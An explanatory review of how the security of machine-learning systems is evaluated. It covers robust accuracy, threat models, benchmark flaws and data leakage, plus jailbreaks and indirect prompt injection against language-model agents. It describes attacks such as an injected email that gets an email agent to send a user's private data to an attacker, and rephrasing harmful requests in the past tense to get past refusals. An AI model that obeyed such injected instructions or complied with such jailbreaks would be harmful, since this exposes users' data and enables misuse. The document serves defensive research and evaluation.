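# Measuring the security of machine learning against attackers, and why current evaluations fall short

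## What a security evaluation measures

Machine-learning systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. They include spam filters, malware detectors, fingerprint readers, image classifiers and chatbots, and someone gains when any of them fails. A spammer, for example, wants advertisements to get past the filter. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on these systems and of defences against them. In a security evaluation, someone (the designer, a customer or a rival research group) attacks a system under stated rules and reports how often it withstood the attacks.

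The ordinary test of a classifier, a system that sorts inputs into categories, does not do this job. The tester sets aside n labelled examples, runs the classifier f on each, and counts the correct answers:

accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its correct label, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The result predicts future performance only if later inputs come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the test examples. Statisticians call this condition stationarity. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, point out that an adaptive attacker violates this condition by changing the inputs in response to the classifier. Cross-validation, the standard practice of repeatedly splitting the collected data into training and test portions, does not solve this problem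 because all the data was gathered before the attacker responded.

Accuracy is also an average, but an attacker needs only one error to exploit. If a filter handles 99% of ordinary mail correctly, the remaining 1% is an occasional nuisance for ordinary senders. A spammer who finds a single message in that 1%, however, can send it a million times.

### Kinds of attack, and what the attacker knows

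Evasion means changing an input after training so that the model handles it wrongly. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio, 2025), a lecture on twenty years of the field, gives a toy example. A spam filter adds up a weight for each word it finds: +2 for "start", +1 each for "bang", "portfolio", "winner" and "year", −3 for "university" and −4 for "campus". A total above zero means spam. A stock tip containing all five positive words scores +6. The sender misspells "start" and "bang", which subtracts 3 points, and adds the word "campus", which subtracts 4 more. The total falls to −1, so the filter lets the message through, and a human can still read it.

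In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. In a privacy attack, the attacker uses the model's answers, without changing them, to learn something confidential, such as whether a particular person's record was in the training data, or to make a working copy of a confidential model.

Language models introduced two more kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a language model to give help it should refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or an email, to redirect it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains an official vocabulary for attacks on machine learning, most recently updated in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The OECD describes it as covering evasion, poisoning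 and privacy attacks on predictive systems, and adding supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse, and the security of agents for generative systems.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how the output responds to a small change in each part of the input. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, or develop an attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), an earlier survey with the same title as the lecture, notes that anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the features are pixels, and that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows roughly what its training pictures looked like.

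### Two numbers

For classifiers, the usual measure of security is robust accuracy: the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under every change the attacker may make. The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the size of the change δ:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Only the minimum distinguishes this measure from ordinary accuracy. An input counts as correct only if no permitted δ causes a misclassification, so one harmful change among billions of harmless ones is enough to make it count as an error. What ‖δ‖ measures depends on the application. For images, it is often the largest change to any single pixel. For spam, Biggio, Fumera and Roli used the number of words that a spammer inserts or disguises, and they repeated the evaluation with increasing numbers of words to see how gradually the filter's performance declined.

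Language models have no single correct output to preserve, so evaluators count the attacker's successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the parts down for jailbreaks. P is a harmful request, τ is the transformation that disguises it, L is the target system, and J is a judge (a person, a rule or another model) that returns 1 if the response meets the criterion for success. With one attempt per request,

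attack success rate = (1/n) · Σᵢ J(L(τ(Pᵢ)); Pᵢ)

For a classifier under a single attack, robust accuracy and attack success rate can be computed from each other if the classifier's ordinary accuracy is known. When the success rate is taken over the inputs the classifier got right before the attack, measured robust accuracy is accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). For example, a classifier with 95% accuracy that loses 40% of those inputs to the attack has a measured robust accuracy of 57%. But robust accuracy is defined over every permitted change to an input, while a success rate covers only the attacks that were run.

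A second gap lies between the requests in the test and the requests that matter. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate of a probability that nobody observes directly. Three things determine that probability: what really counts as success, which goals attackers pursue and how often, and the conditions under which they work. The judge stands in for the first and the test set for the second. Unless the evaluator says what the judge and test set are meant to represent, it is hard to say what the success rate estimates.

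### A worked example

A linear classifier shows how much the average case and the worst case can differ. Suppose the classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1. It multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the products to get a score, and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. An input with a score of 0.5 has a margin, or distance to the wrong answer, of 0.5. The attacker may change each feature by at most ε = 0.06.

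The best attack is easy to find. It lowers every feature with a positive weight by 0.06 and raises every feature with a negative weight by 0.06. Each change lowers the score by 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.006, so all 100 changes together lower it by 0.6, from 0.5 to −0.1, and the answer flips.

If the changes stay the same size but a coin toss decides the direction of each one, each feature still moves the score by 0.006, but about half push it up and half push it down, so they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and the typical shift (the standard deviation) is 0.006 × √100 = 0.06, a tenth of the attacker's. The answer flips only if at least 92 of the 100 tosses match the directions the attacker would choose, and the chance of that is below one in a quintillion. A tester could therefore try random changes for years without seeing a failure that an attacker with the weights produces on the first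 try.

The gap between the worst-case shift and the random shift widens with the number of features. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the source of this reasoning, gives the worst-case shift as ε·m·n for n features with weights of average size m. This shift grows in proportion to n, while the random shift grows only with √n. For a small image of 784 pixels with equal weights, the worst-case shift is 28 times the random one.

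They also showed this on real data. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% after a worst-case change of 0.25 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, though people can still read such digits. Random noise was a poor test of security, and training on it also gave little protection. A neural network trained without any protection misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, and networks trained on images with two kinds of random noise did about as badly, at 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on attacked images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

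Goodfellow and colleagues went further and proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly around each input, but later evidence weakens that explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) computed exactly how a network's output varies along a line between two inputs. It found substantial non-linearity even within small changes to the input, with more in the attack's direction than in random ones. The example therefore shows, using the arithmetic of linear models, that random testing can miss a worst case, but it does not explain why deep networks have such worst cases.

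### What an attack can prove

The linear classifier is also useful because its true breaking point is known. The absolute values of its weights add up to 10, so changing each feature by at most ε moves the score by at most 10ε. The margin is 0.5, so the answer can flip only once ε reaches 0.05.

A tester who does not know this could try a million random changes at ε = 0.06, see no failure, and wrongly conclude that the input is safe at that size. One well-aimed change at 0.06 flips the answer, which shows that the breaking point is 0.06 or lower. A short calculation for ε = 0.04 gives a largest possible shift of 0.4, which is less than the margin, so the breaking point must be above 0.04.

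The same holds for any system. A successful attack gives an upper bound on robustness: the system is at most this strong. A certificate, meaning a proof that no attack within a stated threat model changes the output for a given input, gives a lower bound. A failed attack gives neither. It may be decent evidence if there is good reason to think that this attack would have found a weakness had there been one, but that reason has to come from somewhere other than the failure. Over a whole test set,

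certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 images, attacks succeed on 400, and proofs show that no allowed attack can succeed on another 250. Whether the other 350 can be broken is unknown, so the true robust accuracy is between 25% and 60%. A paper that reports "60% robust accuracy" is giving the upper bound.

Most papers are in that position because, as Biggio notes, proofs are feasible only in simple cases. His lecture also gives an example of the mistake. In 2013 Nedim Srndic and Pavel Laskov tested detectors of malicious PDF files. With their most aggressive evasion strategy, 50% of malicious files evaded a linear detector, but only 0.025% evaded a non-linear one. They called this robustness surprising and had no rigorous explanation for it, but suspected that the non-linear transformation was too hard to invert. That same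 year, Biggio and co-workers published an attack that follows the detector's gradient and doesn't require inverting the transformation. In 2014 Srndic and Laskov used this attack to show that non-linear PDF detectors were vulnerable, so the 0.025% figure, though correct, had measured only the success of one strategy.

White-box access narrows the gap between the damage a test measures and the worst an attacker could do, but it does not necessarily eliminate it. Biggio and Roli describe white-box tests as worst-case evaluations that give "empirical upper bounds" on the damage an attack can do. An attacker who knows less than the tester cannot in principle do better, but the measured damage is an upper bound only if the tester also found the best attack. The tester is guaranteed to find it in the linear example, but generally not for a deep network.

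A reported success can also mislead, because the attack may not have succeeded. Checking whether an image classifier has changed its answer only requires comparing two labels, but deciding whether a chatbot's reply gives real help with a crime requires judgement. If the judge counts a failed attack as a success, the upper bound is no longer valid.

### Where the questions came from

Biggio and Roli date the field to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and co-workers studied how spam filters can be evaded. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek followed soon after. The weakness became famous a decade later, when researchers found it in deep networks too. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) gave the first broad classification of attacks, sorting them by whether the attacker influences training, how specific the target is, and whether the aim is to get something past the system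 or to make it unusable.

The paper also gives an early warning that characterising an algorithm by its performance under a particular type of attack would start an arms race, with attackers devising types that the evaluation had not represented. Its alternative is a proof for a very simple detector, which draws a sphere of fixed radius around the average of normal network traffic and flags everything outside. An attacker feeds the detector points at the sphere's edge, so that each retraining moves the centre towards the intrusion that the attacker wants accepted. If the sphere is initially based on N genuine points, moving its centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points, or about 6,400 for 1,000 genuine points and a distance of two radii. The bound holds for every strategy in the model, including ones nobody has thought of, but the detector is a toy example, and the paper lists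 "quantitative measurement" among the open problems.

Biggio, Fumera and Roli turned the idea of simulated attack into a procedure. The designer states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, then works out how such an attack would change the training data, the test data or both. The designer then builds data sets with those changes and measures performance on them in the usual way. A designer can use this procedure to test for the attacks they can imagine.

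Between the two papers, in September 2012, machine learning and computer security researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The report on the meeting, *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Joseph, Laskov and colleagues, 2013), lists security evaluation metrics among the topics of its 22 invited talks. According to the workshop's page, also titled *Machine Learning Methods for Computer Security* (Schloss Dagstuhl, 2012), participants saw a need to properly characterise what "secure" should mean for a learning system, and for benchmarks to assess an algorithm's security. The manifesto that followed, also by Joseph and colleagues, included formal methods with provable guarantees among the priorities.

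Progress on that list has been slow. Ten years later, *Security of Machine Learning* (Biggio, Carlini and colleagues, 2023), the announcement of another Dagstuhl seminar, said that the field still had no comprehensive theory or design methodology. Language models have arguably set the field back. In his lecture, Biggio contrasts older work on toy problems that had a clear mathematical statement with attacks on language models, which are more realistic but have a poorly defined target.

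A current security evaluation consists of an assumed attacker, test data, an attack, a human or automated judge of each attempt, and a statistic that summarizes the judgments. The attack may come from a shared suite so that different systems face the same one. Some evaluations also estimate the resources an attacker would need to break the system, and a few include a proof. Changing any of these parts can change the result even when the model stays the same. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) cites experiments in which the attack success rate varied with the attacker's budget, the model's configuration and the template around the prompt.

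## Stating who the attacker is and what they can do

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as part of the defence, because without one nobody can show that the defence has failed. If a paper claims only that a classifier is "robust", a critic who fools it with a heavily altered picture has not refuted the claim, because the author can reply that it never covered such pictures. One counterexample would refute the more specific claim that no change of up to 8/255 per pixel alters the classifier's answer.

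### How each choice moves the score

A usable threat model states the attacker's goal, knowledge, capability and budget. The goal is the outcome the attacker wants. For example, a malware author wants a malicious program to be classified as harmless, and gains nothing when a harmless program is classified as malicious. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the model's weights, its training data and the defences around it. Capability is what the attacker can change, and the budget limits the size of the change, the number of queries or the computing time.

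An attacker who accepts any wrong answer has an easier job than one who needs a particular wrong answer, so a model's true robust accuracy can't be higher against the first attacker than against the second. Accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a network to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. It classified 46% of the pictures correctly against an attacker who had its weights, and more than 64% against attackers who did not.

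Changing the attacker's capability had a far larger effect on the same team's network for handwritten digits. That network stayed above 89% accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, removed the limit and let the attacker redraw the background as long as the digit stayed readable, and accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a random line across the picture, which takes no knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

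The linear classifier described earlier was provably safe on one input when the attacker's budget was ε = 0.04, but it failed on that input at ε = 0.06.

### The 8/255 setting

Researchers studying image classifiers largely settled on one threat model. A digital picture stores each colour of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each number by up to 8, about 3% of the range. The attacker also knows the model completely. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that uses this threat model for CIFAR-10, with a limit of 4 instead of 8 for the larger photographs in ImageNet. The limits came from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that no allowed change would alter a picture's true label.

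That property lets a program do the scoring. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and each can take up to 17 values within the limit. One human label covers up to 17^3072 pictures, a number with about 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, and computing the exact robust accuracy is generally intractable, but a program can check every picture an attack produces against that label. Because everyone uses the same pictures and the same limit, their results are comparable. In 2021 the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations, and the best CIFAR-10 model scored 66.56%.

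Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to obey such a limit. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or re-film a television screen, because their viewers will tolerate it. A spammer creates an image from scratch. A thief unlocking a stolen phone can show the camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attacker needed a change that no human could notice, and found no compelling case. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over instead of subtly altering it, the attack that papers often cited. Pixel limits are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it counts as a large change for most images.

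They also complained that a defence can make a simpler attack easier. An attacker can send ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, and many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on such pictures. Ian Goodfellow, one of the co-authors, disagreed on this point. He argued that the number of errors usually matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them, and that designers should weigh accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy under attack according to how often they expect an attack. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a hardened model was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

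*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) makes nearly the opposite objection, that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong because even simple detectors catch almost all of them. But the experiments used AutoAttack, the leaderboard's standard set of attacks, which aims to cause errors and doesn't try to avoid detection. The paper also found other attacks with similar success rates that were much harder to detect, so the high detection rate is due more to AutoAttack than to the 8/255 limit.

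Goodfellow and colleagues meant small perturbations to be a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, and hoped that solutions would carry over to harder problems. Carlini and colleagues concede that the limit on perturbation size does not match real threats well, but argue that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. This holds only if a realistic attacker can make those small changes. Someone who uploads an image file can set every pixel, but someone who paints a sign or writes a program lacks that control. A low score at 8/255 therefore suggests that a photo filter is insecure, but a high score is only weak evidence that any system is secure, as the redrawn digits showed.

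### What observed attackers do

Four years after Gilmer's criticism, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that appeared at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% ran their evaluations on images and 80% used benchmark data. Only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% experimented on real systems. Even basic terms had different meanings in different papers. For example, a "white-box" attacker had the training data in one paper but not in another. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component.

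Their industry cases look very different from the 8/255 setting. Facebook's defence against spam has four layers. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour that no normal user would show. The content classifiers that researchers usually attack are mainly in the fourth. Blocked spammers typically cannot tell which layer blocked them, and an attack that needs thousands of rapid queries would probably fail at the first.

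The phishing case provides direct evidence about attackers. In July 2022, a security company's detector, which compares screenshots of web pages with known brands, marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The tricks were simple and didn't require gradients: 25 pages had the brand's name in an altered style, 23 had a blurred logo, 20 had the logo or other parts of the page cropped, and 16 left the name out.

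This is good evidence that crude methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses refined ones. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they cannot prove how a given page was made. They also do not discuss a bias in their sample. It contains only pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would miss any attack good enough to get a phishing page classified as harmless with high confidence.

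### Why assume a stronger attacker

Security engineers have long argued for assuming that attackers know a lot about the system. In the nineteenth century, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, stated the assumption as "the enemy knows the system". According to *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011), cryptographers go further and tacitly assume that if an algorithm for breaking the system exists, the attacker will find it.

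*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) acknowledges that hiding how a system works may make it harder to attack, but warns that relying on this creates a false sense of security. Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. For example, the defender may keep secret the random numbers it draws anew for each input. A fixed random vector added to every output does not qualify, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

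Attackers can also reuse methods that more skilled people have found. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *LLMail-Inject*, ran a public contest in attacking an email assistant, then had GPT-5.4 list the techniques in the successful entries. They used the list to generate 500 new attacks, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2. Reusing the contestants' methods took much less expertise than finding them.

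The two sides are partly answering different questions. A company deciding what to fix this year should start with the attacks it sees. Anyone who claims that a defence works needs to assume attackers with perfect knowledge, since attackers will study the defence once it is in use. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that this assumption is legitimate in research.

But the argument from cryptography justifies only the attacker's full knowledge in the 8/255 setting, not the small budget. Modern cryptography limits its attacker to a feasible amount of computation because real attackers have finite computers. Nothing comparable stops an attacker from changing a pixel by 9 instead of 8. The standard setting therefore assumes attackers who know more than real ones but can do much less, and a paper that calls its result "worst-case" has usually considered only the worst case within the budget.

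### Why language models are harder to pin down

For images, the limit kept attacks realistic and also ensured that the right answer stayed the same. If an attacker replaces a cat with a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" is correct. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that jailbreaks need no such limit. A model should not give instructions for a bomb whatever the user types, so any text is a fair attack. Attackers can also retrain models with public weights. This would have been pointless with an image classifier, since anyone can ruin a classifier by retraining it.

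The goal is also vague, because a chatbot can give harmful help in countless wordings and people disagree about which replies are harmful (a later section covers how to judge them). Some successful attacks are trivial. For example, a user who gets the model to repeat a harmful passage they supplied has learned nothing new. Rando and colleagues consider the counter-argument that jailbreaks are conceptually simpler, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions, which makes that rule hard to define or test.

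One team did try to supply a limit. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, allow only prompts that could plausibly occur in real text. They counted how often each token (a word or piece of a word) follows another in a collection of about a trillion tokens, and from these counts they compute a score for every run of eight tokens:

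perplexity = (∏ 1/P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7), for n = 2 to 8

P is the estimated probability that token wₙ follows token wₙ₋₁, so rare pairs raise the score. The cut-off lets through 99.9% of ordinary text. The strongest attack was a random search over text added to the request. Across ten open models, it succeeded 89% of the time without the limit and 82% of the time after Boreiko's team adapted it to the limit. On Llama 2 7B, its success rate fell from 82% to 63%. An attack that rewrites the request in fluent prose averaged 13% with or without the limit. The rule is precise and takes little compute to check, but it excludes odd-looking text without restricting persuasion.

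*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposes narrowing the goal instead. For example, an evaluator could test whether an attacker can get a model to use slurs, which a program can detect much more reliably than "harm". An evaluator could also train a model to withhold a key unless it receives a particular hidden input. A successful attack is then known to exist, so if an attack fails, the evaluator knows the attack is weak. In an ordinary jailbreak test, a failure could mean either that the model is strong or that the attacker is poor.

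They also give the case against their own proposal, which is that narrow tests might miss the next weakness. Image defences that did well against small perturbations failed against simple colour changes, and people, not automated attacks, discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense got past most leading models of the time. Rando and colleagues disagree less than they seem to, since they too recommend formal sub-problems for research that aims at scientific understanding, and open-ended attacks for showing real dangers. The record of the 8/255 setting suggests that a narrow problem is useful for comparing and improving attacks, but that passing it does not show a model is secure in general.

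### Two threat models for one email agent

Agents make part of the problem easier again, because an action such as sending an email either happens or does not. Take an assistant that reads a user's mail, answers questions about it and can send messages. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) separates an attacker who writes the agent's task from one who only controls content that the agent reads. Two threat models along those lines might look like this, with illustrative budgets:

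| | Outsider who sends an email | User who abuses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Get the agent to send the user's private data to the attacker | Get the agent to write a scam email that it should refuse to write |
| Knowledge | How the defences work, but not the private data or the user's exact request | The whole conversation, including every reply, but not the weights |
| Capability | Writes the text of one incoming email | Writes all the user's messages, over many turns |
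| Budget | 10 emails per victim, plus unlimited practice on a private copy | 200 messages before the provider closes the account |
| Success | The agent calls its sending tool with the right data and address | A judge finds the email usable as a scam |

For the outsider, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, write the attacker's problem as a search for the best injected text x:

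x* = argmax over x of E[A(M(u, d, x), d)]

Here u is the user's request, d is the private data, M is the agent's output, and A equals 1 if that output contains a call that sends d to the attacker, and 0 otherwise. E averages over requests and data that the attacker cannot see, so one email has to work in many conversations. The tester invents a set of conversations with fictional secrets, tunes the injection on them, and measures success on conversations not used for tuning. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on a later version of the model, measures the share of simulated secrets that an injection extracts and gives the highest rate that any of its attacks reached.

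The test also needs to include the rest of the system. In the contest that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, a contestant's email had to get past any detectors and trigger a tool call with the correct arguments. In some levels, the assistant's search also had to retrieve the email. Contestants knew how the defences worked, but they did not know the system prompt or the exact name of the tool, and they could not see the model's output. Of 208,095 distinct prompts, about 29,000 triggered the tool, but only about 3,000 of those also evaded the defences. An evaluator who left the detectors out of the threat model would have counted nearly ten times as many successful prompts.

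Testing against an abusive user requires skilled people who can hold long conversations and change tactics after each refusal, because people still found stronger jailbreaks than automated methods did, as Rando and colleagues note. The tester also needs a judge and a written standard for what makes a scam email usable, but has little need for simulated inboxes or secrets.

A good result on one test does not imply a good result on the other. Shi and colleagues observe that even a perfectly safe model could follow an injected instruction, because forwarding an email is a legitimate request. A defence that marks incoming mail as untrusted, meanwhile, does not stop a malicious request that the user types. Neither test would cover an attacker who has tampered with the model or one of its tools before the conversation starts. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI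 Agents* (2026) lists such attackers separately from outsiders and malicious users.

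## Test data and what it leaves out

A threat model defines which attacks count, but a tester also needs examples of those attacks and of ordinary inputs. Most testers take both from existing collections. Many of these collections have flaws, and researchers have measured the effect of some flaws by correcting them and testing the same system again.

### Old and artificial data

For years, the standard test for a network intrusion detector was KDD Cup 99, the data set for a 1999 competition. Its traffic came from a 1998 simulation of a US Air Force network. In 2009 Mahbod Tavallaee and colleagues found that about three-quarters of its records were duplicates, so a detector could score well by recognising a few very common kinds of traffic. They released a version without the duplicates, called NSL-KDD, but its attacks still dated from 1998.

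CIC-IDS2017, from the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity, is newer but also artificial. It covers 40 hours over five days on a test network with 25 simulated users. A program called CICFlowMeter grouped the packets into flows, or records of single connections. According to *Flow Exporter Impact on Intelligent Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024), a timing flaw made the program end connections wrongly and build incorrect flows. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists further problems users reported, including duplicated packets, incoherent timestamps, wrong labels and outdated attack tools.

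Researchers have since released corrected data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), which describes CIC-IDS2017 as still among the most used intrusion benchmarks, started from the corrected release and still removed exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. Encrypted traffic data has similar problems. *SoK* (2026) audited 13 public data sets and found that their makers had labelled flows too coarsely and filtered the data too strictly. Its experiments showed that both practices can hide a classifier's failures to recognise its target traffic.

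Phishing researchers often rely on old email because recent private mail is hard to obtain. Many take their genuine messages from Enron, an energy company whose employees' mail became public during the investigation that followed its collapse in 2001. If the phishing messages are more recent, a classifier can separate the two groups by their age. Phishing also changes fast. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, cite a 2019 finding that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next.

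### Training on the future

Even recent, genuine data can give misleading results if testers ignore its chronological order. They usually shuffle all the samples before splitting them into training and test sets, so a malware detector may be trained on programs from 2016 and tested on programs from 2014. Malware comes in families of closely related programs, and after shuffling, the training set is likely to contain a relative of almost every malicious program in the test set. When a new family appears after a detector is in use, the detector's training data contains no programs from that family.

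Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. They tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, first with shuffled data and then by training on 2014 and testing on the following two years. They also varied the share of malware. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

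F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Detector and split | F1 with 10% malware | F1 with 90% malware |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, shuffled | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| DREBIN, in time order | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| MaMaDroid, shuffled | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| MaMaDroid, in time order | 0.32 | 0.96 |

A realistic share of malware among Android apps is about 10%. At that share, putting the data in time order cut DREBIN's F1 score by a third and MaMaDroid's by more than half. At 90% malware, the drop nearly disappears because even a program that labels every app as malware scores high. Its precision is 0.9 and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 of 0.95, compared with DREBIN's 0.94. With 10% malware, the same program scores 0.18.

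The time-ordered scores are somewhat harsh, since they cover two years without retraining and a company would normally update its detector. But an extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), reports that detectors may perform inconsistently over time even when they are retrained.

### Recurring errors in security papers

Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, looked for ten errors in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Every paper had at least three of them, at least in part. A shorter version, by Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2024), in *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, gives the share of papers in which each error was fully present:

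| Error | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Sampling bias: the data does not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Data snooping: training uses information unavailable in practice, such as later samples | 57% |
| Testing only in the laboratory | 47% |
| Unsuitable performance measure | 33% |
| Spurious correlations: the model relies on clues unrelated to security | 20% |
| Missing or weak comparison methods | 20% |
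| Unsuitable threat model | 17% |
| Inaccurate labels | 10% |
| Settings tuned on the test data | 10% |
| Ignoring how rare attacks are | 10% |

Counting partial cases raises the share of papers with sampling bias to 90% and the share with data snooping to 73%. The papers were not a random sample, and the ratings depend on judgement. Still, when Arp and colleagues surveyed the papers' authors, all 49 who replied accepted that their paper might have at least one of the errors.

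An Android experiment in the same study shows that several of these errors can occur together. Researchers often collect harmless apps from Google Play, while much of the malware in public collections comes from Chinese app stores. Arp and colleagues combined 10,000 harmless Google Play apps with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores, then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 malicious ones from Google Play. DREBIN's recall fell from 96% to 85%. The web address of Google Play had been among its five strongest signs that an app was harmless, so it had partly learned to tell the stores apart. Its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, so reporting accuracy alone would have hidden most of the problem.

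### Near-duplicate requests

Test sets for language models have some of the same defects. AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests, is one of the most widely used sets for testing jailbreaks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that several dozen of its entries amount to asking how to build a bomb. Others, such as a request to produce a music video, are impossible for a text model to fulfil.

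*Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) measured the repetition by scoring how similar each request was to every other, with 1 meaning identical. Over 45% of AdvBench's requests had a match at 0.95 or above. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench, a newer set of harmful requests, was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, though its GSM8K comparison sample had only 3.5%.

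The comparison with GSM8K is imperfect because AdvBench's requests are mostly single-sentence commands, which may get high similarity scores even when they ask for different things. The 0.95 figure is therefore more convincing than the 0.85 one.

Duplicates distort an attack success rate by counting some requests more than once. If 36 of the 520 entries ask for the same bomb instructions, a model's handling of that one request can move the result by about seven percentage points. Duplicates also make the result look more precise than it is, because 36 nearly identical answers provide little more information than one.

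Golchin and Wetter also found that the requests in AdvBench repeatedly contain phrases such as "without getting caught", which real attackers would have good reason to avoid. A model could therefore score well by refusing any request that sounds criminal.

### Test prompts in the training data

Developers train language models on huge amounts of public text, which may include the tests later used to evaluate them. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. They judged that data leakage definitely or probably affected 47 of them, at least in part. For 27 of those, the evidence was indirect, such as a test set having been online before the model's training data ended. To measure the possible effect of leakage, they trained models on 20% of the test data for a software-vulnerability task, which raised the F1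 score by about 0.08 to 0.11.

PIGuard is a small model that screens text for prompt injections before an agent reads it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested it alongside 14 other detectors, each set to raise a false alarm on 1% of harmless inputs. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, a public set of injections hidden in emails, tables and answers to coding questions. This was the best score of any detector tested, but PIGuard caught only 2.1% on AgentDojo, a simulated environment for agents. PIGuard's published training data contains 1,116 BIPIA inputs.

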